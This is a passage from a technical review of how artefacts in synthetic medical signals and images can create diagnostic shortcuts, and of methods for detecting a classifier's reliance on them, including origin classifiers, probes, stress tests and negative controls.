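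The team tested the method on the output of a diffusion model and a GAN. It concentrated images with artefacts in the most anomalous 1%, with areas under the curve of 0.97 and 0.91. Three imaging scientists flagged about two-thirds of the images in that group, 1.5 to 2 times the rate in the least anomalous group. This agreement is only moderate, and the scientists evidently saw faults in many images that the method ranked as normal. Both synthetic datasets had Fréchet scores within the range usually reported for medical images, so a developer who relied on that score would have had no warning of the artefacts.

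The method detects only the kind of fault it measures, so it would miss a ripple inside the breast. A version for ECGs would need its own measurements, such as the interval between the P wave and the QRS complex.

### Rhythm and bursts in synthetic heart sounds

Bao, Bi and colleagues applied measurements of this kind to four-second heart-sound clips in *Diffusion-Based Heart Sound Generation* (2026). They trained a diffusion model on clips from a public collection of 3,240 recordings, each labelled normal or abnormal. The model generates a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, and a further step turns the spectrogram into sound.

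Their rhythm score measures how well the loudness of a clip matches a delayed copy of itself:

$$\text{rhythm score}=\max_k\frac{\sum_n e_n\,e_{n+k}}{\sum_n e_n^2}$$

Here $e_n$ is the loudness at moment $n$ minus the clip's average loudness, and the delay $k$ ranges from 0.33 to 1.5 seconds, the plausible length of a heartbeat. If the beats are regular, a delay of one beat lines up the loud moments, so the score is high. The delay with the highest score is also an estimate of the length of a beat. The team's "explosion score" is the largest amplitude in a clip divided by the median amplitude, so a sudden click raises it. The table gives medians.

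| Measurement | Real clips | Synthetic clips |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm score | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Explosion score | 31 | 39 |
| Length of a beat (seconds) | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The synthetic recordings have about the right heart rate, but their rhythm is less regular and they contain more sudden bursts. The comparison used only 20 real and 20 synthetic clips. The difference in rhythm looks fairly clear, since the interquartile ranges of the real and synthetic scores do not overlap. The difference in bursts is less clear because those ranges do overlap.

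Even a real difference in these scores may not affect a classifier. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that converting spectrograms to sound can introduce faults. Their classifier takes spectrograms as input, so it never receives a burst that arises in the conversion.

The classifier was trained on real clips and tested on both real and synthetic ones. Its accuracy was 92% on real clips and 83% on synthetic ones. However, 78% of the real test clips were normal, compared with 50% of the synthetic ones, so recall for each class gives a fairer comparison.

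| Test clips | Normal clips recognised | Abnormal clips recognised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 93.6% | 87.4% | 90.5% |
| Synthetic | 95.2% | 70.4% | 82.8% |

The entire drop in performance is in the abnormal class. The classifier classified nearly 30% of the clips generated as abnormal as normal, compared with about 13% of real abnormal clips. A diagnostic classifier trained on the synthetic clips might therefore learn from many "abnormal" examples that show little sign of disease. The classifier in this experiment was trained on real data and tested on synthetic data, so the result does not show how one trained on synthetic data would perform on patients.

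Discarding implausible clips could make that problem worse. A faint or irregular murmur can lower a clip's plausibility scores, so Bao and colleagues warn that strict selection may remove signs of disease along with the artefacts.

Two clinicians judged 80% and 85% of the synthetic clips to be plausible heart sounds, compared with 95% of the real ones. But they recognised only 15% and 25% of the real abnormal clips as abnormal, so their approval of a synthetic clip is poor evidence that it contains the right signs of disease.

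### Whether quality scores predict usefulness

*The Beauty or the Beast* (2023) compared three image generators on similarity scores and on how much their images helped to train classifiers. It cautions that the relationship between the two is "often more complex than a simple correlation". *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) argues that the usual scores do not account for anatomical consistency and clinical interpretability, and proposes a different score for medical images.

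A larger comparison suggests that the problem may not be limited to one score. García-Hidalgo and colleagues published it in *European Radiology* in June 2026, and OC Academy's *Why Synthetic Radiomics Data Fails Clinical Validation* summarises the findings. The study concerns radiomics, in which software reduces a scan to measurements such as a tumour's shape and texture. The researchers used three generators on 50 public datasets, calculated five quality scores, and compared the scores with the change in a model's performance in simulated external validation, a test meant to imitate use on data from elsewhere.

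Quality and performance were moderately correlated across all the results, but not within the results for any single generator. This can happen when one generator is better than another in both respects. Suppose generator A always has quality scores near 0.9 and usually improves performance, while generator B always scores near 0.5 and usually reduces it. The combined results then show a correlation, even if the difference between A's scores of 0.88 and 0.92 doesn't help predict which dataset will benefit.

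Developers often have to choose between versions of one generator or decide whether to use its output for a particular disease. Choosing the generator with the best quality score gave worse results than training on real data alone, according to OC Academy. The study used tables of measurements, not signals, so the result may not apply to ECGs, but it is still a good reason not to accept a synthetic dataset on the basis of its similarity score.

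### The real-versus-synthetic test

A developer can train an "origin classifier" to distinguish real recordings from synthetic ones, regardless of diagnosis. The classifier learns which differences separate the two, so the developer doesn't have to choose a distance measure in advance.

The developer first processes the real and synthetic recordings using the same sampling rate, filters, length and file format. Otherwise the origin classifier may detect the hospital's mains filter instead of a generator artefact. The two sets should also contain the same mix of diagnoses. The developer then splits the data into two parts, keeping each patient's recordings in the same part, trains the classifier on one and calculates its AUROC on the other.

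The null hypothesis is that real and synthetic recordings come from the same distribution:

$$H_0:\;P_{\text{real}}(x)=P_{\text{synthetic}}(x)$$

If that is true, no classifier can do better than guessing on new recordings, except by luck. With $n$ real and $m$ synthetic test recordings, all independent, the standard error of AUROC under the null hypothesis is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+m+1}{12\,nm}}$$

If an origin classifier can't distinguish real from synthetic recordings, its AUROC has a standard error of 0.029 when tested on 200 of each, so the AUROC should fall between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of tests. A result of 0.60 would be good evidence of a difference. With 2,000 of each, the range narrows to 0.48 to 0.52, and even 0.53 would be statistically significant, though the difference might be too small to matter.

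An AUROC near 0.5 means only that this origin classifier, with this much training data, did not separate real from synthetic recordings. A larger network or one with a different design might. It therefore makes sense to use at least the same design and input for the origin classifier as for the planned diagnostic classifier.

### A trial with chest X-rays

Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, studied how well an origin classifier could protect an archive from synthetic chest X-rays submitted as real. They trained it on 1,500 real X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1,500 images attributed to a generator called Cheff. A general-purpose image network, DINOv3, turned each image into numbers, and a linear classifier used them to calculate a score $s(x)$ for how synthetic the image seemed.

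To set the threshold, they used another 3,000 real X-rays, with scores $s_1,\ldots,s_{3000}$, and calculated

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s(x)\}}{3001}$$

for each new image, where # counts the real X-rays that scored at least as high. The program flags the image if $p(x)$ is at most 0.05, which happens when fewer than 150 of the 3,000 seem as synthetic. If new real X-rays resemble those 3,000, it should wrongly flag about 5% of them.

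The team tested the classifier on new images, including 5,000 from SynthCheX, a dataset made by a generator whose images were not in the training data. They compared it with two simpler classifiers, one using only six pixel statistics and the other using only eight image-quality ratings from a medical AI model.

| Input to the origin classifier | Real NIH images flagged | Cheff images flagged | SynthCheX images flagged |
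|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 features | 4.8% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Six pixel statistics | 2.2% | 60.3% | 55.6% |
| Eight quality ratings | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

An origin classifier using DINOv3 features distinguished synthetic images from real ones with an AUROC of 0.985 for the unseen generator. A developer who had run only the quality-rating test might have concluded that the two were indistinguishable. Visual quality seems largely unrelated to detectability. When the team used an AI model to pick the 20 best of 1,000 SynthCheX images, 17 passed a quality check, compared with 8 of 20 picked at random. But only one of the 17 also got past the origin classifier, compared with two from the random selection.

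The main classifier missed 323 of the 5,000 SynthCheX images. One trained on SynthCheX instead missed 114 of the 1,000 Cheff images, while one trained on both generators detected every synthetic image. A classifier may therefore miss a new generator's output only because the artefacts are unfamiliar. Developers who test their own synthetic data can avoid this problem by training a new origin classifier on that data. The problem matters more to people who use a ready-made detector or check a dataset for undeclared synthetic recordings.

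Routine processing reduced the classifier's performance more. After JPEG compression, its AUROC for SynthCheX fell from 0.987 to 0.841, and at the original threshold it flagged 82% of real NIH images as synthetic. Resetting the threshold on compressed images reduced false alarms to 6.5%, but the classifier then detected only 49% of the SynthCheX images. Training on processed images recovered part of the lost performance.

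The classifier also flagged 59% of 957 real X-rays from another collection, Open-I, as synthetic. It had partly learned how the NIH images differ from others rather than what makes an image synthetic. A useful control is to run the same test on real recordings from two hospitals. If a classifier can separate those with an AUROC of 0.95, a similar result for synthetic recordings need not indicate an artefact.

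### Detectable origin and diagnostic failure

Synthetic recordings can be easy to tell from real ones and still train a good classifier. Kaisti and colleagues' best R-wave detectors were trained on signals that were often plainly unrealistic, and any origin classifier should easily identify those signals as synthetic.

Synthetic recordings can pass this test and still produce a useless diagnostic classifier. For example, a generator could produce perfect ECGs but swap the labels, marking every healthy trace "ill" and every ill one "healthy". If the two classes are equal in size, the real and synthetic ECGs have the same distribution, so the origin classifier's AUROC is 0.5. Yet a diagnostic classifier trained on the synthetic ECGs would be wrong about nearly every patient, because it learns from the labels as well as the recordings, and the test compares only the recordings. A less extreme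 version of this fault occurred in Alzantot and colleagues' comparison, where a third of the output from two generators did not look like the intended rhythm.

The test can even rank two generators in the wrong order, as the earlier worked example shows. In that example, an artefact averaged $-3$ in all patients and in healthy synthetic cases, but $+3$ in ill synthetic cases. A second generator might produce an artefact that averages $+3$ in every synthetic case, ill or healthy.

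| Artefact in synthetic data | Origin AUROC from the artefact alone | Sensitivity of the best synthetic-trained rule on patients |
|---|---|---|
| $+3$ in ill and healthy cases | above 0.999 | 84% |
| $+3$ in ill cases only | 0.75 | 0.6% |

The shared artefact is much easier to detect, but the best diagnostic rule does not use it because it has no link to the label. The artefact confined to ill cases ruins the diagnosis, yet it is harder to detect because half the synthetic recordings lack it. Even if the origin classifier also used the clinical feature, its score for the second generator would be about 0.86, still lower than for the first.

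### Comparing the artefacts in each class

Running the test separately for each diagnosis is more informative. Ill synthetic cases are compared with ill patients, and healthy synthetic cases with healthy people. For the artefact confined to ill cases, AUROC would be nearly 1 among the ill and 0.5 among the healthy, which shows that the artefact is linked to the label.

In a study that Zanchi and colleagues cite, a technician distinguished real from synthetic ECGs with 63% accuracy for normal rhythm and 75% for atrial fibrillation. This is one person's judgement, but it suggests that the generator's faults may have been more visible in the atrial fibrillation recordings.

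An origin classifier can have the same AUROC on healthy and ill cases even if their artefacts differ. For example, synthetic recordings of one class might have a ripple at 40 cycles per second and those of the other at 60, and the classifier could detect both equally well. To check for this, a developer can train an origin classifier on healthy cases and test it on ill ones. If it does much worse there than one trained on ill cases, the artefacts probably differ.

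When the developer suspects a particular artefact, a direct comparison is simpler. For a measurement $m$ that the disease should not affect, such as the power of the signal at very high frequencies, the developer calculates the average in each of the four groups and then

$$\Delta=(\bar m_{\text{synthetic, ill}}-\bar m_{\text{real, ill}})-(\bar m_{\text{synthetic, healthy}}-\bar m_{\text{real, healthy}})$$

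If the generator changes $m$ equally in both classes, $\Delta$ is zero. For the two generators in the table above, it is 0 and 6. Bao and colleagues could have compared the classes this way for bursts in heart sounds, since they measured ten clips from each, but they report the classes together, so readers can't tell whether bursts are more common in abnormal clips.

Similarity scores can also fail to reveal the problem if they are calculated on pooled classes. If a generator raises a measurement by 0.5 standard deviations in ill cases and lowers it by the same amount in healthy ones, the Fréchet distance is 0.25 within each class but only 0.014 for the pooled data. That measurement alone would separate the synthetic classes with an AUROC of 0.76.

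All these comparisons need real recordings of ill patients, and developers often turn to synthetic data because they have too few. With 73 real and 73 synthetic cases of flutter, the standard error of AUROC is 0.048 even if the developer could test on every case, so a score of 0.59 could be due to chance. A difference between the classes may also come from a badly simulated clinical feature, which is a fault but not a generator artefact.

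Developers can check synthetic data without patient recordings by trying to predict the diagnosis from a part of the signal that the simulated disease should not change. For example, simulating left bundle branch block alters only the ventricles, so the P wave should be the same with and without the block. If a classifier given only P waves can predict the block in new simulated ECGs, the simulator has created a link between the P wave and the block that the simulated disease does not explain.

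## Testing the trained classifier for reliance on artefacts

A real-versus-synthetic test can reveal an artefact in synthetic recordings, but the diagnostic classifier may not rely on it. To find out whether it does, a developer has to examine the classifier itself. Some methods show which parts of a recording influence the classifier's output, or what information its internal layers contain. Stronger methods alter the suspected artefact and measure the effect on the diagnosis.

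### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each point of a recording by how much it contributed to the classifier's output. Many methods calculate the scores from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if that point changed slightly. Developers usually display the scores as colours over the trace. If an ECG classifier relies on a test pulse in the first half-second, the scores should be highest there.

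Maps work less well for an artefact that runs through the whole signal, because its contribution is spread over many points. Suppose a faint ripple contributes 6 to a classifier's score and the P waves contribute 2. A ten-second ECG sampled 500 times a second has 5,000 points, so the ripple contributes 0.0012 per point. Twelve P waves lasting 0.1 seconds each cover 600 points and contribute about 0.0033 per point. The P waves would look almost three times as bright as the ripple on the map, even though the ripple contributes three times as much to the score.

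Two cues can also occur in the same part of a recording. In Nonaka and Seita's simulated atrial fibrillation, the artificial oscillation fills the gap where the P wave should be. If a map highlights that gap, the classifier may be responding to the missing P wave or to the oscillation.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs. They then examined the networks with four kinds of attribution map and two other types of explanation. When the researchers knew what to look for, the maps could confirm that a network used the tag or the stripes, but they were less effective for the blur. The maps also gave false alarms, highlighting a cue in networks that did not use it.

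The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped them detect a shortcut unless they had been warned that there might be one. Even then, only a method that tests for a named concept helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. Generator artefacts are often unexpected and too faint to see.

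*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It evaluates a method by comparing the method's explanations for models with and without the shortcut. A developer with a single classifier can't make this comparison because they have no version known to be free of the shortcut.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a method that compares three networks: the one being tested, a balanced network trained on data where the suspected attribute does not predict the label, and an attribute network trained to recognise the attribute itself, such as the patient's sex. OSCAR divides every image into the same regions, ranks the regions by their attribution scores for each network, and takes each region's median rank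 over all test images. It then measures how closely the tested network's ranks match the attribute network's, after removing whatever the balanced network's ranks can explain.

This partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97 for networks trained on strongly biased sets of face photographs and chest X-rays, in which only 50 of 10,000 images broke the link between sex and label. The correlation fell as the team added more such images, to about zero for X-rays and below zero for faces. The team suggests that the cues for sex are local in faces and more diffuse in chest X-rays.

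OSCAR replaces a subjective reading of single maps with a statistical test, but Achara and colleagues tested it only on images. It assumes the images are aligned, so an ECG developer would first have to align the heartbeats. Even then, the developer would learn little from ranking regions about a ripple that affects every region equally.

### Probes of the internal layers

A network turns a recording into a list of numbers at each layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something other than the diagnosis from one of these lists, such as whether the recording is synthetic or which device made it. If the probe succeeds, the list contains that information, but the network may not use it for the diagnosis.

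Achara and colleagues also used probes to detect patients' sex in their networks. For chest X-rays, the probe's AUROC was 0.92 in a strongly biased network and 0.91 in a balanced network of the same design. The balanced network was much more accurate on its worst-performing group of patients, so the probe's AUROC could not be used to distinguish a network that used the shortcut from one that largely did not. In another design the AUROCs did differ, at 0.88 for the biased network and 0.76 for the balanced one.

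A probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing about the artefact. Suppose a developer runs a probe for origin on 100 ill recordings, 90 of them synthetic, and 100 healthy ones, 10 of them synthetic. If the network has learned the disease perfectly and nothing else, the probe can classify origin correctly 90% of the time by labelling every ill recording synthetic and every healthy one real. Running the probe separately for each diagnosis avoids this error.

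*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general correction. The method, ICON, takes the diagnosis and a list of candidate cues, and estimates how much of the variation in a layer each one explains. Where two explain the same variation, ICON assigns it to the one that contributes more strongly. It also reports how much variation remains unexplained.

To test ICON, the team added an image of a microscope lens to photographs of skin lesions. They first examined a network trained without the lens, using test sets in which the lens appeared increasingly often with melanoma. An ordinary probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the lens, while ICON attributed less than 1% to it in the last two layers. When the team trained networks with the lens in 0% to 90% of melanoma images, the share of importance ICON attributed to the lens at the output rose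 from about 0% to 43%.

The lens was detectable in the early layers of both the clean network and one that used the shortcut, since both received it as input. In the clean network, it faded before the output.

Rane and colleagues then applied ICON to a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. ICON identified the patient's sex as the main cue. When the team retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%. This drop is better evidence of a shortcut than the ICON result alone, and the team recommends following up ICON's findings with such tests. ICON can only assess cues on the developer's list, and it may underestimate a cue that the network represents in a non-linear way.

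For the same reason, a probe's failure to find information does not prove that the information is absent. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, examined three large networks pre-trained on EEG recordings. Differences between people explained 13 to 89 times as much of the variation in the networks' internal numbers as they would in random numbers. After the team removed the directions that encoded identity, a linear probe could no longer identify people, but a non-linear classifier still could in one of the networks.

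Removing identity information also improved diagnosis-like predictions by 6 to 12 percentage points in the main data sets where each person had recordings of both classes. The information that is easiest to find in a network can therefore make its predictions worse.

A probe also doesn't reliably predict how well a network will do on new data. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) compared probe results with performance on new data across several EEG and ECG networks. In one group of EEG tasks, the networks that contained the most information about recording conditions did worst under new conditions. But on PTB-XL, the network that did worst contained almost no information about the recording site.

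### Stress tests

A stress test changes one property that should not affect the diagnosis and checks whether the classifier's output changes. It checks the invariance condition more directly than a probe or a map does, because the classifier receives the same recording with and without the cue.

Adebayo and colleagues used a simple version to confirm which networks relied on their planted cues. They took images that the network had not assigned to class $j$, added the cue linked to that class, and measured how many the network now assigned to it:

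$$\text{spurious score}=\frac{\text{images reassigned to class } j \text{ after adding the cue}}{\text{images not assigned to class } j \text{ before}}$$

They counted a network as relying on the cue if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

Removing a natural cue is harder. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues use a diffusion model to remove a pacemaker or chest drain from an X-ray while changing as little else as possible. They note that a classifier's accuracy may differ between patients with and without a pacemaker for reasons other than the device itself, so comparing the two groups cannot confirm a shortcut. Comparing the classifier's output on the same image before and after the edit avoids this problem.

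Editing may itself leave artefacts in the recording, especially when a generator does it. A developer should therefore also make a sham edit, which puts the recording through the same process without changing the cue. If the sham edit also changes the classifier's diagnosis, the stress test is invalid.

### One EEG with three references

An EEG channel measures the voltage between an electrode and a reference. The reference may be the average of all electrodes, the electrode at the top of the head (Cz), or a pair of electrodes on the ears. Software can convert a recording from one reference to another, which changes the traces but not the brain activity behind them. Mussabayeva and colleagues used this conversion to create a shortcut whose effect they could measure.

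The experiment used normal and abnormal recordings from the NMT collection, each prepared with all three references. A network turned every version into a list of numbers, and two simple classifiers learned to diagnose from these numbers. The training data for the "exposed" classifier paired one reference with the abnormal recordings, while in the training data for the "control" classifier the reference was unrelated to the diagnosis.

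The team tested both classifiers on the same 185 held-out recordings, changing only how much each version of a recording counted towards AUROC. In one test, the reference had the same link with the diagnosis as in the exposed classifier's training data. In another it had no link, and in a third the link was reversed. The table gives AUROC for one of the ten networks.

| Classifier | Link as in training | No link | Link reversed |
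|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 0.828 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Control | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.768 |

The team's measure of reliance, $G$, is the exposed classifier's loss minus the control's:

$$G=(A^{\text{exposed}}_{\text{as trained}}-A^{\text{exposed}}_{\text{reversed}})-(A^{\text{control}}_{\text{as trained}}-A^{\text{control}}_{\text{reversed}})$$

where $A$ is AUROC. For this network, $G$ is about 0.23. Across two training methods, with five networks each, it averaged 0.20 and 0.22.

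For example, the exposed classifier gave one normal recording a 76% probability of being abnormal with the average reference, but 14% with Cz and 19% with the ears. The control classifier's probabilities for the same recording were 36%, 34% and 32%. Over all recordings, changing the reference changed the exposed classifier's diagnosis in 44.5% of cases and the control's in 13.8%. Even a classifier trained on data in which the reference does not predict the diagnosis is somewhat sensitive to the reference, so only the difference between the two rates is evidence of a shortcut.

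Mussabayeva and colleagues then removed the two directions in the network's numbers that best distinguished the references. This brought $G$ almost to zero but changed AUROC, both within each reference and across references, by less than 0.002, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed the shortcut. Removing random directions left $G$ unchanged.

They repeated the test on 8,888 real ECGs from PTB-XL, recorded with two devices. Of the ECGs from one device, 82% were normal, compared with 29% from the other. They examined classifiers built on two pre-trained ECG networks, ECGFounder and CLEF-Small. They approved a removal only if it outperformed random removals and was unlikely to lower ordinary AUROC by more than 0.01 for ECGs or 0.02 for EEGs.

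| Classifier | $G$ before removal | $G$ after removal | Change in ordinary AUROC | Removal approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, diagnosis training only | 0.197 | −0.001 | 0.000 | yes |
| EEG, diagnosis and reconstruction | 0.225 | 0.001 | 0.001 | yes |
| ECGFounder | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.004 | yes |
| CLEF-Small | 0.060 | 0.022 | −0.039 | no |

CLEF-Small relied more on cues linked to the device than ECGFounder did, although its layers contained less information about the device. A probe for that information would therefore have ranked the two models' reliance in the wrong order. Removing the device direction from CLEF-Small also removed information useful for diagnosis.

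The ECG results do not show that the classifiers used marks left by the device itself, because doctors also used the devices at different times and on different patients. A classifier given only age, sex and recording year had a $G$ of 0.061. The EEG experiment avoids this ambiguity because the same recordings appear with every reference. Its main weakness is that the team split the data by recording and could not rule out that some patients were in both the training and test sets.

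### Removing the background from EEG and ECG

EEG power falls as frequency rises. Narrow peaks, such as the alpha rhythm, stand out above this background. The background also varies with age, alertness and disease, so a classifier may rely on it, though researchers often describe classifiers as using the peaks.

Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG*, tested how much classifiers depend on the background. They split each recording into frequencies, each with an amplitude $|X(f)|$ and a phase $\varphi(f)$, and fitted a smooth curve $a(f)$ to the background. They then divided it out without changing the phases:

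$$X_{\text{flat}}(f)=\frac{|X(f)|}{a(f)}\,e^{i\varphi(f)}$$

Finally, they turned the result back into a signal and rescaled it to its original size. The sham version went through the same steps except the division by $a(f)$. The team trained the classifiers on ordinary recordings and tested them on all versions. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average recall over the classes. Guessing between two classes scores 0.5.

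| Task | Network | Original | Sham | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake or asleep (EEG) | EEGNet | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.502 |
| Normal or abnormal EEG | EEGNet | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.707 |
| Normal or abnormal EEG | BENDR | 0.781 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Imagined left or right fist (EEG) | EEGNet | 0.744 | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Normal or abnormal ECG | ResNet1D-Wang | 0.860 | no clear change | 0.512 |

The accuracy of BENDR, a pre-trained EEG network, fell to chance on flattened recordings, and the sham had the same effect. BENDR was therefore sensitive to the processing itself, so its use of the background cannot be judged from this test. Without the sham, the drop would have looked like complete dependence on the background. The sham had no significant effect on any other network.

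Two checks suggest that flattening did not reduce accuracy on EEG mainly by damaging useful parts of the signal. Networks could still distinguish sleep stages N2 and N3 after flattening. Bindra and Panwar also simulated classes that differed only in their background and classes that differed only in their peaks. After flattening, the classifier could still distinguish the classes with different peaks, but did no better than chance on those with different backgrounds.

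The background may be a legitimate sign of disease, so relying on it is not necessarily a fault. In the collection of normal and abnormal EEGs, the abnormal group was older, so the background could have been a cue for age. After the team matched patients by age and sex, flattening still reduced EEGNet's performance by 0.087, compared with 0.097 before matching. The matched test had only 174 people, but it suggests that age does not explain the whole effect.

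The evidence for ECGs is weaker. Three networks lost 0.32 to 0.36 in balanced accuracy, and still lost about 0.30 after matching by age and sex, but the fitted curve explained only 27% of the variation in a typical channel's spectrum because regular heartbeats produce strong peaks. Dividing by this curve strengthens fast components relative to slow ones, so it may also distort the P wave, the QRS complex and the T wave.

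The sham cannot rule this out because it involves no division. The team also had no second ECG task that flattening left intact, as they had for EEG with N2 and N3 sleep. They describe the ECG analysis as a proof of principle.

### Planting artefacts in real ECGs

In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) planted known shortcuts in the PTB-XL ECG dataset and tested whether language models could find and disable them. They trained a network to recognise several groups of diagnoses, including myocardial infarction (a heart attack). In the training data, an artefact appeared in 98% of ECGs with infarction and 2% of the others. In the test data, it appeared in a random half of all ECGs, so it no longer predicted the diagnosis.

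The experiment used three artefacts: mains hum, which is steady interference from electrical wiring; a calibration pulse at the start of the recording; and a muscle filter, which removes detail above about 20 cycles per second. An attribution map would have little to highlight for the muscle filter, because the cue is the absence of detail. A learned generator that makes its ECGs too smooth would produce a similar cue.

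The stress test was to change only the artefact and count how many infarction diagnoses changed. Three language models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) then examined and edited each network. They were told only that the network did worse at a second hospital, especially for infarction, and that it should not rely on anything in a recording that does not come from the heart. Each model could run the network up to 30 times, on practice ECGs or on signals the model had written.

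| Artefact | Infarction diagnoses changed: before editing | After Opus | After GLM | After DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mains hum | 81% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Calibration pulse | 91% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Muscle filter | 75% | 2% | 3% | 14% |

Opus and GLM identified all three artefacts, while DeepSeek missed the muscle filter. After the edits, AUROC for infarction on new ECGs rose from 0.67–0.69 to 0.83–0.86 in eight of the nine cases. DeepSeek's edit for the muscle filter reached only 0.79. The shortcut was useless in the test data, so the rise shows how much relying on it had reduced diagnostic performance.

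Varam and colleagues also included a network with no planted shortcut. It did worse at the "second hospital" only because the patients there had more severe conditions. None of the language models falsely reported an artefact as the cause.

In each case, the best edit still had an AUROC 0.007 to 0.029 lower than the best conventional repair. The language models had to identify the artefact themselves, whereas the conventional repairs included further training on ECGs with the artefact added at random, which a developer can do only after identifying it.

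The team gave each language model only one attempt per artefact, and the models' training data probably included PTB-XL. The team also chose networks that the shortcut had clearly harmed and that did not fully recover when the artefact was removed from the input, so fainter shortcuts may be harder to find.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a test in which there should be nothing to find. The clean network in Varam and colleagues' study is one example. Mussabayeva and colleagues provide another, a pair of ECG devices with almost no link to the diagnosis. For that pair, $G$ was 0.00007, so their stress test did not falsely indicate reliance on a shortcut.

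A negative control can also show that an apparent success is not real. In another experiment, Varam and colleagues gave language models the weights of EEG networks and asked which of six tasks each network performed. One model, GLM, chose correctly for 33% of the networks when it also had the electrode names, twice the 17% expected by chance. But it named one of the real tasks about as often (29%, on the same scale) for control networks that had random weights or had been trained on scrambled labels. It was evidently choosing plausible tasks without inferring them from the weights.

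To check a simulator for artefacts, a developer can generate two classes of recordings that have different labels but no simulated disease. In Nonaka and Seita's simulator, the developer would run the fibrillation program with the P wave left in, the oscillation turned off and the normal heart rate restored, then train a classifier to separate these recordings from normal ones. If the classes differ only in their labels, the classifier's AUROC on 1,000 new recordings from each class should fall between about 0.475 and 0.525 in 95% of tests. A clearly higher score means that the simulator has introduced a difference between the classes that is unrelated to the simulated disease.

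The same approach would test the simulated ECGs of Gillette and colleagues, who used different numerical methods for different atrial diseases. The developer would simulate the same healthy atria with both methods and label each ECG by the method used. If a classifier could tell the methods apart, a diagnostic classifier could use the same difference as a shortcut for the disease.

With a learned generator, the developer can assign labels to real recordings at random, train the generator on them, and then try to classify its output. This test would suit Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff's two GANs, whose synthetic classes were far easier to separate than real ones. If the classes were just as easy to separate after training on random labels, the way the GANs receive labels would be a likely source of artefacts. A classification score slightly above 0.5 would be less informative, because two random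 groups of patients always differ a little and the generator may reproduce the difference.

A test with meaningless labels can detect a shortcut only if the labels pass through the generator. Shuffling the labels after generating the recordings breaks the link between the artefact and the label, so the classifier will score about 0.5 even if the original data contained a perfect shortcut.

### A stress test for simulated atrial fibrillation

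Few studies have tested generator artefacts directly. Raja Babu and colleagues varied whether the ultrasound images within each view were real or synthetic, and found that the classifier's answers followed the images' origin. Wimmer and colleagues tried to remove the marks that image generators leave, but barely changed them. The attribution-map studies, OSCAR, ICON and all three signal studies above concern other shortcuts, such as sex, a recording device or a planted hum. Their methods should also work for generator artefacts, and are easier to apply with a hand-built simulator because the developer can change one setting at a time.

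A developer can test a classifier trained on Nonaka and Seita's simulated fibrillation and normal ECGs by generating new recordings, then generating each one again with a single change, such as adding a wave. Using the same random numbers both times keeps the beats and QRS complexes the same. A standardisation step normally subtracts the mean of the simulator's output and divides by its standard deviation. The developer should use the original recording's mean and standard deviation for the altered version too, or adding a wave will also shrink the rest of the trace.

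If the simulator's oscillation repeats six times a second, raising it to seven or eight should not change the classifier's diagnosis, because fibrillation waves in patients usually come at roughly four to nine per second. Restoring the P waves should change the diagnosis, because their absence is the clinical feature. Replacing the simulator's white noise with recorded electrode noise of the same power should make little difference.

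| Change | Sound classifier | Classifier that relies on the oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| Fibrillation: new random noise of the same kind (sham) | still fibrillation | still fibrillation |
| Fibrillation: oscillation moved from 6 to 7 or 8 per second | still fibrillation | many become normal |
| Fibrillation: P waves restored, oscillation kept | probability falls sharply | still fibrillation |
| Normal: oscillation added, P waves kept | still normal | many become fibrillation |
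| Both classes: white noise replaced by recorded noise | little change | errors if the noise hides or resembles the oscillation |

The size of the frequency change matters. If a network detects the oscillation with a filter lasting $T$ seconds, shifting the frequency by $\Delta f$ reduces the filter's response to roughly

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi\,\Delta f\,T)}{\pi\,\Delta f\,T}\right|$$

of its original size. With a one-second filter, moving from six to seven per second reduces the response to zero. With a 0.2-second filter, even moving to eight leaves about three-quarters of it. A classifier could therefore pass this test while still relying on the oscillation, so the developer should also change the wave's shape and, in separate tests, lower its height.

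The P-wave test needs careful interpretation because the altered recording contains contradictory signs: P waves, a fast heart rate and fibrillation waves. A good classifier may become less certain without classifying the recording as normal. If neither restoring the P waves nor changing the oscillation has any effect, the classifier may rely on heart rate, since the simulator also gives fibrillation recordings a faster rate. Slowing the beats without changing anything else would test this.

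If swapping the noise shifts the scores of both classes in the same direction, the classifier has adapted to the simulator's noise. It may need a new threshold, but it isn't using the noise as a shortcut, because both classes have the same kind of noise.

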